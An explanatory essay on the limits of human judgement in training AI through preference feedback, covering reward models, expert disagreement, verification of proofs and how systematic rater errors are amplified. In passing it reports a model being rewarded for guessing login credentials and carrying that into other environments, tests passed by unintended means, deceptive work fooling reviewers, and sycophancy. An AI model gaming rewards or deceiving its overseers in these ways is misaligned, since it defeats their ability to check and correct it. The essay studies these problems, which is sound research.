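# Human judgement as a bottleneck in aligning AI on questions that people cannot reliably answer

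## How human judgement is used to train AI systems

AI alignment is the task of making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people want. Most of the systems at issue today are large language models, programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage will continue. Predicting text is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and a model with no further training will often invent facts or ignore the request. Developers therefore add a second stage of training, in which they have relied heavily on people to read a model's answers and say which are better. A person who evaluates an AI system's answer or action in this way, whether layperson or expert, is a *judge*.

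### Why developers learn from judgements

Few people can express what they want as rules that a machine can use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. The paper uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a formula scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It is unclear how to write that formula for scrambling an egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt often produces a robot that scores well without doing what its owner wanted.

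People can recognise a good result that they could neither define nor produce themselves. In the main experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because, in some tasks, people found them easier than giving a score. About an hour of this kind of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

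Rules for language models would have to cover human values, which adds a further difficulty. Values are so entangled with facts about the world that nobody can cleanly write down one without the other. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019), uses gender as an example. A rule that mentions gender is useless unless the system can recognise gender, and several commercial classifiers misclassified 1% of white men but up to 34% of black women. Asking people about particular cases avoids the need to write values down separately from facts.

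### From one choice to a trained system

Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a language model whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The model produces two answers. Answer A says that ibuprofen is a common painkiller and is safe at the dose on the packet. Answer B says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, alongside some blood-pressure drugs, harm the kidneys, and suggests asking a pharmacist about an alternative. A judge reads both answers and picks B.

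*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set the standard template for the next stage. In it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked the model's own answers to prompts from a set of 33,000, between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking produces many comparisons at once, since four ranked answers give six pairwise comparisons and nine give 36.

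These comparisons train a second model, the *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate an output. It takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number. The link between the numbers and the judge's choice is a simple formula. If *d* is the score of answer B minus the score of answer A, then the predicted probability that a judge prefers B is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred; a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Christiano and colleagues, who used the same formula, compare it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices judges made. The judge's vote for B therefore pushes B's score up and A's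 down. It also raises the scores of other answers that resemble B, but the vote alone does not show which resemblance matters. The judge may have known about the kidneys, or may have just liked the more careful tone.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, however clear the better option is.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to a fresh set of questions (31,000 prompts, for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each one, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. No judge reads these answers. Because the scores are only estimates, and a system that pursues them too hard can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its earlier behaviour. What training maximises is, roughly,

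score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer before this stage),

where β sets how costly drift is. The whole procedure is *human feedback training*; the technical literature calls it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Training models on human preferences worked well enough to become standard. Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, and they preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. But any two contractors agreed on a comparison only about 73% of the time. Reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of the contractors whose judgements they were trained on, and 70% accurate for other contractors. The contractors also had to guess what the customer behind each prompt had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues say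 the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values more broadly.

### Whether the judge was right

Nothing in this process establishes that answer B was correct. The data record which answer the judge preferred, and the reward model learns to predict such preferences. Checking whether the judge chose well requires the *ground truth*, which is the correct answer to the question, known independently of the judgement being tested. For the ibuprofen question, a researcher could look up whether the drugs interact and mark the judge right or wrong on that claim. But the researcher could not look up whether this man should accept a small risk for the sake of a good night's sleep.

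Developers often treat the pooled opinion of experts as ground truth, which is sometimes reasonable. Jafari, Rust and colleagues tested this practice in mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). Three certified psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages from people in distress. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent account of good care, but the accounts conflicted. The panel was small, and three other psychiatrists might have agreed more. Still, an average of these ratings is a compromise between schools of practice, and calling it ground truth would hide their disagreement.

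OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (February 2019), the announcement of a paper by Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, summarises the plan of the time as asking people what they want, training models on the replies, and optimising AI systems to do well according to those models. If people always answered reliably, only engineering problems would remain. Because people have limited knowledge, limited reasoning ability and many biases, Irving and Askell took the central uncertainty to be "will humans give good answers to questions?" They point out that developers can train directly on a source of truth where one exists, so human judgement matters most where there is none and nobody can tell whether the judge was right. They proposed building systems that detect when they are uncertain and then wait, decline or return the question to people. They also proposed social science experiments,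 with people playing the part of the AI, to find out where human judgement fails and whether aids such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, can improve it.

### Training, testing and release

Human judgement is used for more than ranking answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports how the company tested them, lists the work of its paid crowd workers as "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection means choosing the better answer. The other two come after a model has taken shape, when people try to learn what it does and to provoke it into doing something bad.

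A mistake in training changes the model, while a mistake in testing gives its developer a false picture of it. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on contractors' ratings to evaluate InstructGPT, so the people who had taught the system also graded it. A separate group of contractors, brought in as a check, liked InstructGPT about equally well. This rules out a system fitted to the quirks of 40 individuals, but not an error common to both groups. If most people wrongly think ibuprofen is harmless with every blood-pressure tablet, new judges will reward an answer that says so as readily as the old ones.

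Experts also test AI systems, and their judgements can differ sharply. To assess whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone make chemical weapons, Anthropic had specialists work with the model and score its help from 0 to 4. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. A third gave it 0, meaning its help was no better than a textbook or a simple web search.

Someone must then decide whether to release the model, and to whom. In early 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because its testers had found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company gave access only to selected partners, for defensive work. One official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, separately judged how the model changed the company's overall assessment of catastrophic risk. Anthropic acknowledged in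 the model's system card that its assessments of what its models can do "increasingly rely on subjective judgments". The model had reached the top of many of the tests with objective scores, so Anthropic had to weigh noisy trends and the impressions of its own staff.

### AI judges and automatic checks

AI training has mostly moved away from direct human judgement because people are slow and expensive. By 2026, much of the training signal comes from machines.

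One alternative is to train the reward model on the choices of an AI system, called an *AI judge*, instead of a person's. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used a Google language model, PaLM 2, to pick the better output from each pair, and trained the reward model on those picks. The researchers still used human choices as the standard, measuring how often PaLM 2 agreed with them. For summaries, however, they measured agreement only on examples where the human judges had been highly confident, so the result is weak evidence of how well PaLM 2 agrees with people on doubtful cases.

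The other route uses automatic checks instead of human or AI opinions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. In formal mathematics, programs called proof checkers accept a proof only if every step follows by the rules. These checks bring something close to ground truth directly into training, which has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. People are still involved, as Yang and colleagues stress. Somebody has to supply a reference answer or tests for each new task, and a system can pass an incomplete set of tests by doing something nobody intended.

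Developers also combine the two. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes an AI judge that reads the record of a coding system's work and decides whether it succeeded. In the main phase of its training, the judge earned +1 when its verdict matched the test results and −1 when it did not. It therefore learned from tests rather than human opinion, which is possible for code because the tests exist.

This method is harder to apply to the man with the sore back, because no program can test whether an answer to his question is right. For such cases, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as "names the interaction" or "asks which tablets he takes" that an AI judge checks one by one. Yang and colleagues cite Baichuan M2, a medical system that pairs a simulated patient with a program that generates rubrics. They still class its training signal as ultimately human, because medical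 records, conversations and rubric standards determine what it rewards. How directly people are involved varies. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which deals with models that interpret images, ordinary code checks some criteria and an AI judge checks the rest, but leading AI models wrote the rubrics. The paper acknowledges that a poor rubric can limit everything trained on it.

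People's role has therefore shifted towards setting standards and checking the systems that apply them. Anthropic trains its models towards a written constitution, a long statement of the values it wants them to have. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses critiques written by people to teach AI judges what to look for, then extends those criteria to examples labelled with a preferred answer but no reasons. It also compares the AI judges' critiques with the human ones, since an AI judge can pick the right answer for bad reasons.

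Automatic checks also need monitoring. While training Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some of the environments used to teach the model to operate a computer had been rewarding it for guessing login credentials. It also found that related behaviour had spread to environments the model had not trained in. The company audited every environment of that type and removed the faulty ones from future training runs.

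## Which questions people cannot reliably answer

When no program can test an answer, human judgement determines what an AI system learns. One judge's occasional mistakes do limited harm, because other judges will usually outvote that judge. But if most judges make the same mistake, asking more of them doesn't correct it. A *hard-to-supervise question* is one on which human judgement of proposed answers is systematically flawed in this way.

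The definition concerns judging answers, which is a different skill from thinking of them. In the example of the man with the sore back, a judge has to pick the right answer about ibuprofen from the two given, even if she could not have written either. A pharmacist would notice at once that answer A leaves out the interaction with blood-pressure tablets. A group of contractors with no medical training might all prefer A because it is short and reassuring. The question is easy for the pharmacist to supervise but hard for the contractors, so a list of hard subjects means little unless it also states who the judges are and how long they have.

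### Why judges go wrong

Bias is one of four reasons Irving and Askell give for why people's answers are sometimes wrong. When people are asked directly whether something is good, they mostly answer quickly and intuitively, whereas Irving and Askell would like a mixture of intuition and slow deliberation. Some biases are ethical, such as favouring one's own group. They cite an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent about 5,000 résumés in response to real job advertisements and randomly gave each a White-sounding or African American-sounding name. The name affected the chance of a reply. Most people would agree that it should not have, so the experiment shows that employers made errors, even though nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply.

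People may also lack the knowledge to judge an answer. Whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice depends on both medicine and law, and a surgeon may know little about the legal standard of care. Some questions draw on more specialisms than any one person knows. If AI becomes advanced enough, some questions will need deeper expertise than any human has.

Other questions require more reasoning than a judge can do, even when she has the relevant facts. Chess and Go are clear examples, since computers already play both better than any person. Irving and Askell give a larger example, "design the best transit system". A judge can see that a proposed network serves the hospital, but to know that it is the best one, she would have to compare it with an enormous number of others while guessing where people will live and work.

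The last reason is that the correct answer may depend on the community. In a trust game, one player (the investor) hands money to another (the trustee), who decides how much to give back. In one community, the norm may be to return at least half. A researcher could discover this by asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return, rather than how much most trustees *do* return, because behaviour can fall short of the norm. Other communities may have different norms, which a judge will get wrong if she answers from her own habits.

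These causes need different remedies. A briefing on the law of negligence would help the surgeon, and an extra hour would help with a chess position, though not much with a transit system. Neither would help a judge who applies her own community's norm to another community, because she doesn't know that she needs to ask about theirs.

### What the right answer would be

To call such answers wrong, Irving and Askell need to define the right one. They define it as the answer an ordinary person would give if her biases were pointed out in a way that helped her avoid them, she had all the knowledge in the world, and she could think for as long as she liked. Philosophers call this end state *reflective equilibrium*. John Rawls, who coined the term, used it for the point at which someone's general principles and her judgements about particular cases fit together, after she has revised each in light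 of the other.

The economist Robert Sugden, whom Irving and Askell quote, rejects the picture of human beings behind this definition, in which a perfectly rational creature is trapped inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If he is right, removing the errors may not reveal a settled set of preferences. Two people who began with the same opinions might reach different conclusions because they heard the arguments in a different order, and the definition gives no way to tell which of them is right. Irving and Askell describe moral judgement as a messy combination of processes in which reasoning plays a limited part, and concede that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for actual people.

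Sugden's doubt matters more for some questions than for others. Whether ibuprofen harms the kidneys when taken with a particular drug is a factual question. The idealised judge would answer it correctly, but the answer would be true without her, so the doubt does not affect it. But on this account, only her verdict can make an answer right when the question is whether the man should accept a small risk for a good night's sleep. The doubt therefore weakens the definition most for questions of this second kind, where a definition is most needed.

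Nobody can interview the idealised judge, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as specialists or ordinary people with more time, and assume that these are closer to the ideal than the judges under test.

### Mistakes, disagreements and differences in values

Sometimes an answer plainly exists and judges miss it, as when contractors share a false belief about ibuprofen. Better information would put them right.

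Disagreement among experts is harder to interpret, because it can come from a mistake or from different standards, and an observer can't tell which from their verdicts alone. Suppose two doctors read the same file and disagree about whether a surgeon was negligent. One of them may have overlooked a test result, so that the question has an answer and she missed it. Or both may know everything in the file but hold surgeons to different standards of care.

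Some questions may have no single answer because people's values differ. Irving and Askell expect individuals and cultures to disagree about good and bad even at reflective equilibrium. They cite Graham and colleagues, who argue that political views differ because people give different weights to the same basic moral considerations. Two people who weigh loyalty against fairness differently could keep disagreeing even if neither made an error in reasoning.

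When people disagree, a developer needs to know whether someone has made a factual mistake or their values differ, because an error rate makes sense only if an answer can be wrong. The developer can look for better judges to reduce factual mistakes, but better judges will still disagree about values, so the developer has to decide whose view to follow or how to serve people with different views. One rough test is to give both sides the same information and plenty of time. If they then agree, someone had been missing something. If they still disagree, the cause may be their values or an error that the information didn't correct.

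### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by how people can check them, on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Its authors, who include Irving, work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. A *crisp* task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A *fuzzy* task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they do about what a research paper implies.

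People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. Hardly anyone could write down what makes a pattern of pixels a bus, but people can tell whether a photograph contains one. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same group because readers can reliably judge whether a piece is good. They call a fuzzy task *hard to supervise* only if human judgement on it is systematically flawed, and they are most concerned about the task of assessing whether an AI system is safe.

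Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled. Most of them gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues say that the idea lacked supporting evidence, which is a little harsh, because every other wave that physicists knew of travelled through something. But the belief was wrong, and decades of agreement among the best-qualified judges did not reveal the error. The correction came from an experiment whose outcome did not depend on anyone's opinion. Bowkis and colleagues think that this kind of correction works well in physics and less well in fields such as psychology, where researchers find it harder to verify a hypothesis with confidence.

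Tasks that look clear-cut can have parts that depend on judgement. For example, testers who try to provoke a model into misbehaving can report the exact share of attempts that succeeded, but somebody first has to choose which behaviours to look for, construct the situations and decide what each response means.

The set of tasks that are hard to supervise also grows as AI improves. Jan Leike (2023) plotted task difficulty against AI progress in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI. Better systems take on harder tasks, but the limit on how hard a task people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike expected training on human feedback to begin failing once systems passed that limit.

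### When experts help

A developer can hire specialists to answer questions that are hard only for laypeople. But specialists are sometimes confidently wrong, so the developer needs a way to tell which of their judgements to trust. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed one in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose snap judgements were often excellent. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold. The expert's environment must be regular enough that the signs she relies on predict what happens next, and she must have had long practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

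A chess master meets both conditions, while someone who forecasts politics decades ahead meets neither. A radiologist might work with regular material and still learn little if nobody ever told her what the surgeons found. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgement is reliable, because people can feel just as sure when the conditions aren't met.

Many people who judge AI answers are in that radiologist's position. A contractor who chooses between two answers about ibuprofen does not find out what happened to the man's kidneys. Practice may make her quicker and more consistent, but it is not obvious how it would make her more accurate if she never learns the results.

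Answers to mental health questions are especially hard to judge, for two reasons. A reply can affect a distressed person over months or years, and the person rating it never sees those effects. Warning signs are also weak predictors of danger. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians judged suicide risk only marginally better than chance. Their own study, in which three psychiatrists rated AI answers, shows what happens when a developer relies on experts in such a field.

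The researchers wrote messages that varied in how severe the person's condition was and how directly the person described it. Four language models replied to 90 messages each. The psychiatrists, chosen to differ in specialism and outlook, first spent 90 minutes together going over the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their disagreements. Working alone and without knowing which model had written each reply, they then each rated all 360 replies on eight qualities from 1 to 5, for a total of 8,640 ratings.

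The table shows how closely the three psychiatrists agreed on each quality. The first column of figures is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from the raters. The second is the same measure for the average of their three ratings. The third is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for anything lower.

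| Quality rated | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
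| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Averaging the ratings helped, but no quality reached 0.60, the usual threshold for good agreement. Agreement was lowest on boundaries, meaning how clearly the model stated its own limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this scale. A colleague gave ratings of 3, 4 and 5, and the stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that this colleague rated 4. The three raters' scores differed from their shared average by about 0.46 points for replies about attention-deficit disorder, and by about 0.60 for replies that risked encouraging suicide or reinforcing hallucinations.

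In interviews afterwards, one psychiatrist said they first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and passed most replies that would not. Another worried about replies so cold that the person would close the chat and never try again. The third looked for attention to the person's culture and set the strictest standard. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the raters applied different philosophies of care and that averaging their ratings would not reconcile those philosophies.

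That is probably right about boundaries, where the ratings follow such a rigid pattern, but it fits other rows of the table less well. The study defined correctness as conformity with clinical evidence, which is largely a factual matter, and agreement on it was only 0.20. Three psychiatrists who differ that much about the evidence cannot all be right, so some of the disagreement may be plain error. Some of it may also be harmless, because human feedback training mostly uses the order of the replies, and a rater who scores every reply a point lower than her colleague can still rank them in the same order. The study measured only scores, so it doesn't show how often these psychiatrists would have picked the same reply from a pair.

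### Whether checking is easier than producing

If the only people fit to judge a piece of work were those who could have done it, human judgement would be useless for supervising systems more capable than people. The best-known argument that things are better than this comes from Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wanted AI systems to take over much of the research on alignment itself while people checked the results. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

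1. In many fields, checking a piece of work is easier than producing it.
2. Alignment research is one of those fields.
3. If people can check work, they can reward what is good and discard what is bad.
4. So people can get useful alignment research from AI systems even if they could not do that research themselves.

Leike supports the opening claim with a wide range of cases. Football crowds can see who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies judge their employees' work in a fraction of the time it took to do. In computer science, the claim has a formal version. For a large class of problems known as NP, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but most computer scientists believe that for many of these problems it cannot find one quickly. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of sudoku,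 where filling in the grid takes a long time but confirming that a full grid obeys the rules takes moments.

The link to alignment rests largely on evidence from peer review. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers together spend about twelve hours on it. When two committees consider the same papers, they agree on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of papers, about the proportion NeurIPS accepts, would agree 62.5% of the time. The actual rate is therefore less impressive than Leike suggests when he calls it incredibly high for so little effort. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, as physicists who believed in the aether were, so their agreement is only indirect evidence that they are right.

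Leike notes several exceptions to his claim that checking work is generally easier than doing it. Anyone can sign their own name, but telling whether a scribble is that person's signature is difficult. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell whether a pill contains what the label promises, because checking takes laboratory equipment, and the market is full of poor products as a result. He also grants that work made to deceive may be much harder to check, and that checking may lose much of its advantage when the checker cannot try out the work. A reviewer who suspects that code is malicious cannot run it to see what happens, and rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

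The argument from computer science covers only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. These problems make up the class NP by definition, so the belief that some of them are hard to solve does not show that checking is easier than solving in general. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as a single line that prints "hello", but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

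A customer can sensibly respond to this by refusing any program that does not obviously stop, just as people send back contractors' work they cannot follow. This works as long as work that looks sound usually is sound. It fails when a supplier, human or machine, has become good at making unsound work look obviously sound. People can overlook this problem in everyday purchases because they notice only the faults they are able to recognise. The owner of a small firm can tell that the app he commissioned is slow, but he may never find out that it stores his customers' passwords carelessly.

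Even when research is much easier to check than to do, reviewers can end up approving mostly bad work. A reader commenting on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier version of Leike's proposal, objected that choosing research that looks promising to reviewers also rewards research that fools them. Imperfect checking can cause the problem even without deception. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 proposals, of which ten are sound, and a reviewer accepts nine of the sound ones and only 5% of the flawed ones. She sounds reliable, but about 50 of the 59 proposals she approves, or 85%, are flawed.

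Leike has a good argument against complete pessimism about checking alignment research. If the research were no easier to check than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it alone. This would be as much of a problem for human research as for AI research. But Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, notes that scientists rarely judge a colleague's paper on its contents alone. They usually also have good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. Such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system, so its work has to pass a stricter inspection to earn the same trust.

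Carlsmith divides research by how people can check it. In what he calls "number go up" work, a single figure measures success, such as how accurately a model predicts text from the internet. Ordinary experimental science is less clear-cut, since people must judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the distant future, people can only think and argue their way to a view, and they never get to observe the answer. Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of judging this kind of work, because their disagreements last so long.

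Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about people's ability to check it. Some is conceptual, such as devising an overall strategy or arguing about dangers that no current system could exhibit. He thinks building safe superintelligence will take some conceptual work, and he hopes that AI systems that can do experimental research will help find better ways to judge it. On his account, then, the claim that alignment research is easier to check than to produce holds for experimental work but is doubtful for conceptual work. This division resembles Kahneman and Klein's, because in both, people judge well where they regularly learn whether they were right.

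### Mathematics as the favourable case

In mathematics, computers can check proofs that are far beyond what people can understand. Such proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can verify. The mathematics blog Xena reported in *FLT* (2026) that an Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had known to be true since the 1990s, in September 2026. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

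No judge could have formed an opinion of the proof by reading it, but within about a day volunteers had confirmed that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities explain how in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two separate tools showed that the theorem it proved was identical to the official statement of the hypothesis. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs have themselves been mathematically proved never to accept a false proof, assuming the standard axioms of set theory.

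As Torres notes, all of this shows that the proof is valid but not why the hypothesis is true. People don't need to know why it is true to decide whether to believe the result. On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human author for people to read. Readers had to look for mistakes themselves, and with help from AI models they reported problems within hours.

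One step in the Lean check still depended on human judgement. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully. The checks meant that people had to judge one short statement instead of 17 million lines.

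Other results get less scrutiny. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard looked at 290 results that came with code and found about 38 in which the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw the code and assumed that a computer had checked the headline result would have been mistaken.

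Outside mathematics, writing the statement to be verified can be the hardest part. Before a program could verify that a transit plan is the best one, somebody would have to define "best" precisely enough for the program to use. They would have to decide, for example, how many minutes of a commuter's time a bus stop near a care home is worth, and how much weight to give to people who have not yet moved to the city. A person judging the plan without the program would already have been likely to get these questions wrong, or to disagree with her neighbours about them.

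## How errors in human judgement pass into a trained system

Two judges prefer the wrong answer about ibuprofen, one because she skipped a line and the other because, like most people she knows, she thinks the drug is harmless. Skipping a line is a *random error*. Such mistakes differ from one judgement to the next, so their effect shrinks when a developer averages many judgements. The mistaken belief causes a *systematic error*, which averaging does not remove because judges share and repeat it.

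### When more judges help

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a group's vote is more reliable than one person's. His *jury theorem* covers questions with two possible answers, one of them right. An odd number of judges vote independently, and each has the same probability *p* of voting correctly. If *p* is more than one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single judge, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as more judges join. If *p* is less than one half, the majority is less likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches zero as more judges join.

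The exact figure comes from taking every number of correct votes *k* that makes a majority and adding up

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where *n* is the number of judges and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* of them. With 25 judges, a majority is 13 or more. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the sum is about 98%. If each is right 30% of the time, it is about 2%.

A developer's questions will usually include some that judges tend to get right and some that they tend to get wrong. For example, each judge might be right 70% of the time on four fifths of a set of questions about medicines, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth because of a popular misconception.

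| Judges per question | Majority right, ordinary questions | Majority right, misconception questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% | 79% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 80% |

Using 25 judges instead of one is worth paying for, since it raises overall accuracy from 62% to 79%. But accuracy cannot exceed 80% however many judges are used, and each extra judge makes the result worse on the misconception questions. About 17 or 18 of the 25 judges typically vote the same way on both kinds of question, so a developer who checks only the questions on which the judges are closely divided will not find the misconceptions.

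Condorcet's assumption that judges err independently is also optimistic. Judges who read the same instructions and learned from the same textbooks tend to err on the same questions, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 independent judges would.

Survey researchers have long dealt with the same problem. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, list biases that do not shrink as the sample grows, including a tendency to agree and a preference for whichever option comes first or last. Some of these can be corrected easily. Shuffling the order of the two answers turns a judge's preference for the first one from a systematic error into a random one, because it then helps the right answer as often as the wrong one, and averaging removes it. This works because the order is unrelated to what the answers contain. A mistaken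 belief about ibuprofen affects how a judge rates the content itself, so shuffling does not remove it.

### What a reward model learns from a shared mistake

If 70% of judges prefer the answer that omits the danger to the kidneys, the reward model fits their votes best when it scores that answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, above the other. Collecting more votes makes this estimate more precise, but the wrong answer still scores higher. A reward model that predicted the majority perfectly would be wrong on the fifth of questions that most judges get wrong, and as confident on those as on the rest. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a judge chooses at random, but this does not help, because random choices favour neither answer.

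A serious objection to this concern is that neural networks, the kind of program that underlies language models, can learn from data with many errors. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits even if its training data contain twenty random labels for every correct one. On this view, a modest share of bad ratings should reduce accuracy only a little.

A network can learn to read handwritten digits even when each correct label comes with twenty random ones. Spread evenly over the ten digits, the random labels add two to each, so the right digit gets three labels out of 21 and every other digit gets two. With enough examples, the network picks up this small difference. But suppose the labels come from Americans reading European handwriting, in which a 1 often has a long upstroke that makes it look like an American 7. Most of them label it 7, so the network learns that the shape is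 a 7, and a million more labels from the same people would only reinforce the mistake. The network tolerates noise only when the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one, which isn't true when the labellers make a systematic error like this.

A different version of the objection has some merit. A reward model with limited data might learn a simple rule, such as "accurate answers win", and apply it even where its judges would have voted the other way, making it more accurate than they are. However, a rule like "answers that fit popular belief win" predicts the votes on all the questions, while the accuracy rule fails on a fifth of them, so more data should favour the popular-belief rule. How far real reward models move towards that rule is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by subject.

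If training on human feedback only copied its judges, their mistakes on a fifth of the questions would stay limited to that fifth, and a developer could treat them as a fixed error rate.

### How selection multiplies persuasive errors

Training does more than copy errors in human judgement, because it favours whatever scores highest. In the simplest method, called *best-of-N*, the model writes N answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the top one.

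Suppose that 5% of the answers a model might give about ibuprofen are wrong but so reassuring that they outscore all the others. An answer taken at random has a 5% chance of being one of these. If the developer instead generates 50 answers and picks the one with the highest score, the chance is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. With ten answers it is about 40%, and with 100 it is over 99%. The risk rises because the developer is searching more answers for a high score, even though the model and the judges are no worse than before.

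Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general rule. Let *U* be the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher than a given answer. Picking the best of N multiplies that answer's probability by

N × U^(N − 1).

When a system generates 50 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, an answer that outscores 90% of the system's usual answers becomes less than a third as likely to be the output as it would be without this selection, while one that outscores 99% becomes about 31 times as likely. A type of mistake can therefore become more common even if it scores badly on average, as long as a few examples of it score near the very top.

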